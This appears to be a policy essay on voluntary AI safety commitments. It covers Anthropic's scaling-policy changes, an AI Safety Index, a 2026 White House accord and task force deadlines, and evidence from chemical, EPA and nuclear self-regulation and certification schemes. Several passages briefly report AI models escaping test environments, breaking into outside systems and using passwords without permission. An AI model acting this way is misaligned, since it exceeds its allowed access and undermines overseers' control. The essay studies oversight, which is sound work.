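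Anthropic also found its models' risks harder to measure than it had expected. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Slower studies, including a laboratory trial, gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it couldn't persuade them without clear evidence that a model had crossed one. By its account, the political climate had meanwhile turned against regulation.

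A company may also be unable to build some of the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old promise by setting easy requirements for the higher levels, which it had not yet defined, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

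The difficulty of measurement is a good argument for changing how a threshold works but not for dropping the pause, since a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has more reason for caution. The RAND finding supports a different conclusion from the one Anthropic drew. If nobody can yet secure a certain kind of model, the old policy would normally have barred the company from building it, as it was meant to. Only the argument about competitors explains why the company should go ahead anyway.

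Mowshowitz made a similar judgement at the time, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely instead on arguments it found reasonable. He still preferred an open reversal to silently breaking the promise later or changing the policy just before a release. Anthropic did well on this count, because it published its reasons, dated the change, and made it before reaching the higher levels.

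Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times since, and some of the changes tighten it. Version 3.2 gave the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 (July 2026) keeps the appendix on competitors. Version 3.1 had clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and the company used that freedom in November 2026 to delay a training run. Outsiders can't count on it to do so again, because it is equally free to decide otherwise.

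### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, found in its Summer 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some of the companies made the pledge depend on what competitors do. The index's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Several developers, including these four, had also gradually abandoned earlier bans on military uses of their models, although Anthropic kept the two limits that led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

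The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
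| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Existential safety covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival, along with its monitoring and research. Each of the nine companies got its lowest grade in this area, or tied its lowest. The two highest-graded companies in the table are among those that weakened their pledges, so a company can break or rewrite a promise and still get a relatively good grade.

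The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index doesn't directly measure whether companies keep their promises. The experts compared companies with an absolute standard of good practice and chose their own weights. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed. Z.ai earned a D- for frameworks without having published one, because the reviewers credited it for the Chinese regulations it operates under. Companies also get credit on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey. The institute has a position in the debate too, and Fortune quotes its president, Max Tegmark, among the critics of OpenAI's clause about rivals.

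None of this casts much doubt on the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts, but it is a reason to be more careful with the trends in the grades. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F between the winter and summer editions, but the institute also added indicators for military use and real-world incidents in that time, which may explain part of the decline.

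### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic's argument and OpenAI's clause are both based on the assumption that one developer's restraint achieves little while others continue. This is truer of some risks than others. An attacker who wants help with a weapon will choose the least protected model. If three companies sell models capable enough to help and one has no filter, better filters at the other two will stop few attackers, and withdrawing one of the well-protected models will stop hardly any.

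A company that pauses alone can reduce the risk of an accident. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of losing control of a dangerous model. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 per cent. If one company pauses, the chance falls by about a third, to 1 − 0.98², or 4.0 per cent. But if the other two respond by taking more risk, and their chances rise to 3 per cent each, the combined risk returns to 5.9 per cent. In Gan's model, where rivals slow down somewhat, a company acting alone achieved about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. If a common rule would greatly reduce catastrophic risk, a quarter of that reduction would still be very valuable.

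A promise to pause only if competitors do may never take effect. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. Each wants developers in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time and on verifiable terms, and none offers to go first. If every company promises to pause once all the others have paused, they can all keep racing indefinitely without breaking their word. The promises also allow for an industry-wide pause, but nothing in them would start one. For that, the companies would need to agree on a trigger and on someone they all trust to announce that it has been reached.

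One argument for the narrower promises is that companies are likely to keep them, whereas an unconditional promise has no effect if the company abandons it under pressure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company had a 10 per cent chance of keeping an unconditional promise to delay a dangerous model by six months. The expected delay would be 0.6 months. If the company had a 90 per cent chance of keeping a conditional promise of the same delay, that promise would produce more delay only if its conditions were met in more than about 11 per cent of cases. The value of a conditional promise therefore depends on how often its conditions are met. Anthropic's appendix requires either a clear lead or a field of careful competitors, and in 2026 neither looked likely.

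Any developer can also make the argument about rivals. Each can believe that it is more responsible than its competitors and that the world is better off if it stays ahead. Some of them must be wrong, and a promise that lapses whenever a developer holds this belief offers little protection against those who hold it mistakenly.

### The accord of September 2026

The accord of 29 September 2026 covers six companies but leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the White House pledges in 2023. Given this record, a rule for all the leading developers would have been the most natural next step. Of the accord's four commitments, the one on internal controls is the most detailed. Mascellino reports that the controls are to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to keep the model from hacking or entering systems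 in unintended ways. The internal team, the external auditor and the board committee are meant to check the controls.

Outsiders might see a company break its promise about hacking, but the other commitments concern its internal organisation, which the public can't easily observe. Mascellino notes that three signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had recently disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments. Another such incident would be evidence that the controls had failed, regardless of the company's paperwork.

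The accord's supporters expect quite different things from it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the document only "a start". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it "a start". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees a path towards a standard for self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, he considers the framework a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Trump argued for self-policing on the grounds that the models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily.

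Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagrees with the whole approach. Duball quotes his view that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race can reduce the risks. In an example that supports his view, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Staff had raised the problem, but nobody who knew about it had the power to overrule the executives. A board committee that hears directly from auditors could in principle fill this gap, so it is potentially the most useful of the four commitments. Its value depends on whether its members would delay a product against the chief executive's wishes.

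The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and at first it had no dates. The administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that a failure to take responsibility would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it met the six signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and agreed on a timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates.

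| Step for each company | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for building technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Convene independent board members to check compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

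Setting dates is an improvement on the 2023 pledges, most of which had no deadline. The Seoul commitments suggest that a deadline can get companies to produce something. But in the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies commit to the internal standards and only "will aim to" hold the board review, so a company whose committee first meets in March could still claim to have kept its word.

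Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover, and that the companies will communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum. An industry body can spread good practice quickly, but it also acts as an intermediary between the government and any company that falls behind.

All five steps are cheap for companies of this size. Hiring an auditor costs a negligible share of a frontier developer's budget, and none of the steps requires a company to hold back a model. The companies will therefore probably meet most of the dates, but we will learn little from that about how they would behave if an audit went badly. That situation may not arise for some time, because the timetable sets no date for finishing an audit. An auditor hired on 31 December could report in 2028 without any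 company missing a deadline.

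## What voluntary programmes achieved in other industries

Other industries have run voluntary programmes for decades. Sometimes there are public data on pollution from thousands of factories inside and outside the programme, so researchers can compare members with non-members, which is hard to do for AI developers. Three American programmes are especially useful because they put very different amounts of pressure on their members. The chemical industry's Responsible Care began with almost no outside checks. Under the 33/50 programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies for measurable cuts in pollution but couldn't enforce them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects and grades its members, and is backed by a powerful regulator.

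### The rules of Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Many Americans held it against the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

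The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no specific targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but never did. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

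The pressure on members grew slowly. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, members at first had no deadline, and only a hired consultant knew how each was doing. In 1996 the association's board gave them until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice and let one of its committees see the names of members that were behind. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure. Such resignations can raise the average performance of a programme's members even if no company changes its behaviour.

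*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a 1992 test of whether Responsible Care members made their environmental and safety policies public, as the programme required. Campaigners telephoned 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about these policies. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question, or about one in ten of all the facilities called. When the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were able and willing to provide the information.

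### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which American factories have had to report their releases of listed chemicals since 1987. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because the register includes both phosgene, a chemical weapon, and food colouring. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and industry, and counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996.

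Dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, so a simple comparison of emissions would have made the programme look bad even if it worked. King and Lenox instead compared how fast firms improved after 1990, adjusting for size, public visibility, starting emissions and how dirty their sector was. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in firms' yearly changes, but statistically significant.

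That adjustment covers only the differences the researchers could measure. To deal with the rest of the selection effect, King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the influence of any trait that stays constant. This comparison relies on firms that joined or left Responsible Care during the study, and there were few of them, since membership grew only from 130 to 160 firms. The estimate still suggested slower improvement, but it was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox therefore urge caution about the claim that Responsible Care did harm, but they are more confident that it did not help.

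They also compared emissions across the whole industry before and after Responsible Care began. Non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, but members' fell only about 2 points faster. One explanation they suggest is that the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also describe how membership can protect a careless firm, which looks much like a careful one once both belong and can point to its membership after an accident.

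In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove the selection effect with instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a company joins but have no other effect on the pollution being studied. Suppose local politics force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then becomes cheaper for Dow, because it has to do part of the work anyway. If Dow joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana, where New Jersey politics give it no direct reason to change anything. If Louisiana plants whose owners had such outside reasons to join pollute more than similar plants whose owners had none, membership is a plausible cause.

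In the working paper, a simple comparison showed that members' plants emitted about 20 per cent more toxic air pollution per employee than similar plants outside the programme. After the correction, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the original gap was therefore a selection effect, probably because companies that found pollution hard to cut were keener to join. However, the final version of the study, published in 2013 with data on 3,278 plants, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with an equivalent plant outside. That increase equalled nearly four years of the average reduction across the sample, where pollution was falling by 4 per cent a year.

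Such a large change between versions is a reason not to rely on the exact figure. The instruments are also open to question. One is whether a company belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and companies that did may differ from the rest in lasting ways that affect pollution. But the two studies used different methods, and neither found that members cut pollution faster. The working paper's main range allowed for a reduction of at most 2 per cent. There is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution, but weaker evidence that it increased pollution.

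### Accidents and outside certification

The programme may have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

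I find the smaller figure easier to believe. According to the slides for the study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The larger estimate implies that without the programme members would have had 4.31, nearly four times the rate of other plants. That estimate is also based on only 304 accidents and is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect. They suggest that the benefit was limited to the early years, or that non-members had caught up.

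Even so, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a good explanation of why one programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. A company can prevent many accidents cheaply if its managers pay attention, and doing so lowers its insurance and liability costs. To cut pollution, it often has to redesign a production process, and it gained little by doing so because many of the chemicals in the register were unregulated. As the compliance condition implies, a programme without penalties can remind managers to do what already benefits the company, but it gives them little reason to do anything else.

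In 2005, Responsible Care began requiring members to hire accredited outside auditors to certify their management systems, with a first certificate due by the end of 2007 and a renewal every three years. Two studies compared how members' plants and other chemical plants changed after 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no detectable effect on accidents at 1,136 plants, but serious accidents are rare enough that it could have missed a modest improvement.

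One likely reason for the disappointing results is that auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress, but the company still chose the goals. Another is that the law already required most of the programme's activities by the time outside auditors began checking them. In an earlier draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent in 2002.

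### The 33/50 programme

Unlike Responsible Care, the EPA's 33/50 programme had a numerical target. In 1991 the agency began asking companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. Companies set their own goals. Resources for the Future's *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* notes that the pledges were not legally enforceable and that firms could go back on them.

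The EPA (1999) reports in *33/50 Program: The Final Record* that the programme met its target of halving releases by 1994, a year early, and that releases were down 55 per cent by 1995. About 1,300 companies took part. They were only 13 per cent of those eligible but accounted for more than 60 per cent of the 1988 releases. Participants cut their releases by 64 per cent and non-participants by 40 per cent. Of the 779 companies whose pledges the EPA could measure against 1988, 593 met them. The other 186 had pledged to cut their releases by about half but cut them by only 14 per cent.

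The total also obscures differences in toxicity, because it counts every pound of the 17 chemicals alike. Releases of toluene, a common solvent, fell by 199 million pounds, while releases of cadmium, a much more toxic metal, rose by 30 per cent between 1988 and 1995. Cadmium was such a small share of the weight that its increase did not visibly affect the total.

Some of the fall had other causes. One of the 17 chemicals, the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, damages the ozone layer, and the United States was phasing it out under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty. It accounted for about a fifth of the total reduction. But the EPA says releases of the chemicals that don't damage the ozone layer also fell by half.

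The timing of the reductions is a bigger problem. The EPA sent its first invitations in March 1991, and by the end of that year releases had already fallen 32 per cent, almost the full goal for 1992. Companies can't redesign many factories in nine months. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, calculated in *Toxic Substances* (1994) that 40 per cent of the reduction to that point came before the programme began and 26 per cent came from companies that didn't take part. In *More Reliable Source Reduction Data Needed*, it concluded that most of the reduction could not readily be credited to 33/50.

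The EPA's own totals allow a rough test. If the programme worked, participants' lead over other companies should have grown once it began.

| Average yearly fall in releases | Participants | Non-participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1990, before the programme | 10.8% | 3.6% | 7.2 points |
| 1990–1995, mostly during the programme | 14.6% | 8.5% | 6.1 points |

Participants began cutting their releases faster, but so did non-participants, and the gap between the two groups narrowed slightly. This comparison is crude because non-participants had received the same invitation and may have cut their releases to avoid attention. If so, the gap understates what the programme achieved. The result also depends on which companies are in the sample. Among the manufacturers in Innes and Sam's *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (2008), future participants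 had cut their releases by 18.5 per cent before the programme, compared with 35.5 per cent for non-participants.

Academic studies also disagree about the programme's effect. Innes and Sam report that a 1999 study by Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon credited it with significant reductions, but that Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect disappears after accounting for changes over time that affected all firms. According to Li and colleagues, a 2006 study by Gamper-Rabindran found no reduction in several key industries when it weighted emissions by their danger to health.

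Innes and Sam think the programme did reduce pollution, but that fear of inspectors was an important reason for joining. The EPA officially promised participants no relief from enforcement, but if companies expected some anyway, those in most trouble with regulators had most to gain by joining. Innes and Sam tested whether such companies were more likely to join, using data on 325 manufacturers, about half of which participated. A company that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 was 12 percentage points more likely to join. Companies in industries exposed to consumer boycotts were also more likely to join, but they found no sign that firms joined to attract customers who would pay more for greener goods.

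Regulators do seem to have gone easier on participants, as Innes and Sam conclude. The share of participants' plants that inspectors visited in a given year fell from 32 to 30 per cent after the programme began, while the share for non-participants rose from 25 to 28 per cent. If Innes and Sam are right, 33/50 is poor evidence that companies will cut pollution out of goodwill, because participants did so partly in return for protection from laws that already applied to them. A government that offers such a bargain also has to be sure that the pollution cuts are worth more than the inspections it gives up.

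### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran America's nuclear power plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at every plant. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because, after the accident, another meltdown at any plant could have turned the public and the government against every reactor in the country. Federal law also requires the owners of other reactors to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers.

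INPO's inspections are far more demanding than a signed self-assessment. A team that includes experienced staff from other plants spends about two weeks watching people work, interviewing them and looking for weaknesses. INPO then grades the plant. The grades aren't public, but at a yearly meeting INPO shows the industry's chief executives how each plant did. An executive whose plant did badly is therefore embarrassed in front of the few dozen people whose opinion probably matters most to him. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the grades in setting premiums, so a bad grade costs money.

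Embarrassment didn't always work. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut it down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints about the owner's management to the top of the company, and the senior executives left. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. INPO rarely has to call on the regulator, which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", but every member knows that it could.

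Rees considers INPO highly successful, and the record fits that view. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, and no American reactor has melted down since 1979. But all the companies joined at about the same time, so there are no American non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite this as a reason for studying Responsible Care instead. The regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and owners had a financial reason to avoid repeated shutdowns. Any of these could have produced much of the improvement.

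The absence of meltdowns adds little evidence that INPO reduced the risk, because 15 years without one would be unsurprising either way. If the country had 100 reactors, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of a meltdown per year (illustrative figures), the chance of no meltdown in the 15 years between Three Mile Island and Rees's book would be 47 per cent. If INPO had halved the risk, the chance would be 69 per cent.

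Rees's best evidence is therefore his detailed account of how inspections and grades changed what managers did. It makes it plausible that INPO had a large effect beyond the regulator's, but it can't separate the two effects. Separating them may not even make sense if INPO's influence depended on the regulator's power to close a plant.

| Programme | Outside checks | Sanctions | Regulator in the background | Measured effect |
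|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | None required until 2005, then certification of management systems | Expulsion, never used | Ordinary pollution and safety laws, with gaps | No fall in pollution, perhaps a rise; possibly fewer accidents in the early years; no detectable effect of certification |
| 33/50 | A public register of releases, based on companies' own reports | None for breaking a pledge | The EPA, which could inspect participants under other laws | Releases fell by 55 per cent from 1988 to 1995; the programme's share is disputed |
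| INPO | Regular inspections by its staff and by people from other plants | Poor grades in front of other chief executives, higher premiums, reports to the regulator | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant | Large safety gains, with no comparison group to show how much INPO contributed |

The table lists the programmes roughly in order of the pressure on their members, and results seem to improve as pressure increases. But three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the programme with the most pressure also has the weakest statistical evidence. King and Lenox cautiously suggest that self-regulation may need penalties administered by well-informed outsiders.

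### How far the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI is most like nuclear power in its number of firms. Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, compared with about 180 members of the chemical association, so an inspector could visit all six every year. But the nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in separate territories at prices set by regulators, so they lost little by letting a neighbour's engineers inspect their plants. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn things of great commercial value to OpenAI. AI developers would probably need inspectors who work for none of them, but they would have less recent experience of frontier models.

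AI developers share a reputation, but the wish to protect it can lead to better public relations instead of better conduct. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after a major crisis in the industry, and less after Responsible Care began. The programme seems to have protected its members' reputations in the same years that it failed to cut their pollution. Nuclear companies had more to fear from each other's accidents, because the regulator could close their plants and the law made them share the cost. The 2026 accord doesn't make Meta pay for an accident at Google, and it gives nobody the power to shut either company down.

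AI has no agreed measure of harm comparable to pounds of toluene or emergency shutdowns. A law required every large chemical plant, whether or not it belonged to Responsible Care, to report its releases, and researchers needed those reports to show that the programme wasn't cutting pollution. With AI, Wang and colleagues' two scorers often disagreed about whether a company had kept its promises. Near misses may be the most promising substitute. Developers could count the times a model got out of its test environment or used a password without permission, as nuclear operators count emergency shutdowns. But a developer that looks harder will find more incidents, so the count would need common rules and someone to check it. As the cadmium figures show, it would also have to give more weight to the worst incidents.

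The chemical industry took 16 years to add outside certification to Responsible Care. At that pace, a programme that began with the White House pledges of 2023 would not require outside checks until 2039. The accord's deadline for hiring auditors is much sooner, but an AI developer may replace its best model before the auditor finishes the report, whereas a reactor changes little between inspections. An inspector can partly avoid this problem by examining how the company works, for example whether managers fix the faults found in tests. INPO does this by watching people on the job. Responsible Care's auditors also examined management systems, with no measurable result, so an AI programme that copies this approach would have to check what staff actually do as well as the procedures on file.

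Foreign competition may be the hardest difference to overcome. An American household can't switch to a Chinese reactor if its local plant becomes more careful, but a software company can switch to a Chinese model in an afternoon. Four of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's latest index come from China or France. Safety programmes in other industries have crossed borders. Responsible Care has spread to about 60 countries, and after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 the world's nuclear operators, including Russian and Chinese ones, set up an international association that arranges inspections much like INPO's. But those operators hardly compete for customers, and an accident in one country can turn voters against reactors everywhere. AI developers do compete for customers across borders, though an accident in one country might also turn voters elsewhere against AI.

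## When a certificate tells the truth

From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to hire outside auditors, but the audits had no measurable effect on the members' pollution or accidents. Some certificates in other fields have done better, and one did worse. Much depends on how hard it is for a careless firm to get and keep a certificate.

### The market for lemons

Certificates are meant to solve a problem that *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates with used cars. An owner knows whether a car is a lemon (a bad car), but a buyer can't tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which is too low for many owners of good cars. Those owners keep their cars, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls. Buyers then offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

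In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer. At a price of 1, however, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. No cars are sold at any other price p either, because the average quality on offer is p/2, which a buyer values at three quarters of p.

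Safety can disappear from a market in a similar way. Suppose half the suppliers follow a safety procedure that costs 4 per customer, and buyers would pay 10 extra for a safe supplier if they could recognise one. Since they can't, they pay any supplier at most 5 extra. A supplier that drops the procedure saves 4 and still gets the 5, because one supplier hardly changes the share that are safe. As more suppliers do this, the extra payment shrinks towards zero.

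A trustworthy certificate would let buyers pay the 10 only to safe suppliers. It would not help if buyers didn't care about the danger, for example because it threatened only other people. In that case someone else, such as a regulator or an insurer, has to reward suppliers for having the certificate.

### Why cheating has to cost more

Akerlof mentioned schools as certifiers of talent that employers can't see for themselves, and added that the certifier has to be credible. In his 1973 article *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence used education to work out when such a signal is informative. In his account, employers can learn about a worker's ability from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that the degree is harder for less able people to get, for instance because it takes them more effort. The degree is then a costly signal, an action that is easier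 for good performers than for bad ones and so lets outsiders distinguish between them.

Suppose a safety certificate brings a firm 10 in extra sales and costs a safe firm 6 and an unsafe firm 14. Safe firms gain 4 by buying it and unsafe firms would lose 4, so only safe firms buy it and customers can rely on it. If the auditor is less thorough and an unsafe firm pays only 8, that firm gains 2. Every firm then buys the certificate, and customers can't use it to identify the safe ones. Once they notice, they will stop paying extra, and the safe firms will get nothing for the 6 they spent.

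The unsafe firm pays more than the safe one in both cases, but that difference alone doesn't keep unsafe firms from getting certified. The benefit of the certificate must also be higher than the safe firm's cost and lower than the unsafe firm's. A certificate can therefore stop working if it becomes so well known that its benefit rises from 10 to 15, because a cost of 14 no longer keeps unsafe firms out.

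That may be good or bad, depending on what the 14 pays for. If an unsafe firm has to spend it on repairing its faults, a more valuable certificate gives the firm a reason to become safe. The certificate then no longer distinguishes between firms, because all of them are safe and have it. If the firm can spend the 14 on hiding its faults instead, a more valuable certificate leads to more fraud. A certificate improves conduct when repairing faults costs less than the certificate is worth and less than cheating.

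An imperfect certificate can still be useful. If half of all firms are safe, and a certifier passes 90 per cent of the safe ones and 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, then 75 per cent of certified firms are safe. A customer who sees a firm's certificate should therefore raise their confidence in its safety from 50 to 75 per cent. In general, a certificate should raise a customer's confidence only if safe firms are more likely than unsafe firms to hold it.

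### A privacy seal that untrustworthy sites could get

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) applied that test to TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals for websites to display. Microsoft and eBay both had one. Edelman compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a firm on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's software gave each web form a new email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also used a virtual computer to install the programs that sites offered and scan them for spyware.

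Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 per cent) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without the seal. A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have become slightly more suspicious of the site. *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), a later version of the study, repeats the finding.

One innocent explanation is that sites with seals tend to be more complex and so have more ways to fail an automated test. When Edelman looked only at sites with web forms or downloads, the link between the seal and untrustworthiness weakened but remained statistically significant.

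TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that on average 12 per cent of applicants did not earn a seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements are compatible with Edelman's results, because TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor were checking different things. One certified site, maxmoolah.com, offered free gifts to people who signed up for its partners' offers. Giving it one email address brought 485 emails a week, but its privacy policy allowed it to pass addresses on. The seal may have been accurate about such a site's paperwork, while visitors took it to mean the site was safe to use.

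TRUSTe's requirements also did little to make the seal harder for bad sites to get than for good ones. American law already required sites to let people unsubscribe from emails, and credit card networks required them to encrypt card numbers. The fee was up to $7,999 a year, but a fee separates good firms from bad only if the bad ones pay more.

A seal this uninformative should lose its value as customers learn to ignore it. Edelman suggests that it survived because some people learn slowly or not at all, so the good reputation of the first members helped to sell the seal to later ones. The membership lists fit this explanation, since none of the 28 sites with a seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 sites with one in January 2006. Edelman judged all the sites by their conduct at the time of the study, so the figures show who joined, not how the early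 members behaved in 1998.

The rival BBBOnLine privacy seal was harder to get. An applicant had to belong to its local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and follow about three dozen rules on privacy. Of the 287 sites with this seal, 3 (1 per cent) failed SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman credits the stricter checks for this low rate, but three failures are too few to show that these sites were better than average. Among sites with forms or downloads, those with the seal were estimated to be worse than the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant. Strictness also limited the programme's reach. It had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote, and it later closed to new applicants.

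### Certifying how a firm is managed

The environmental standard ISO 14001 requires a facility to review its environmental practices, decide who is responsible for what, and have a plan for correcting problems. It doesn't require the facility to pollute less, or even to show that it breaks the law less often, so it might seem likely to fail as well.

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air rules, of which 151 had the certificate by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators listed each facility as out of compliance. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time and the others 12.5 per cent, a difference of about four days a year.

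Potoski and Prakash then tried to remove the selection effect by modelling which facilities sought certification. Facilities that had been out of compliance about half the time in 1995 and 1996 were more likely to seek it than those with perfect or very poor records, and frequently inspected facilities were also more likely to seek it. After this correction, certification reduced time out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. The gap of roughly −1 point between the two groups would then be the sum of an additional effect of −7 and a selection effect of +6.

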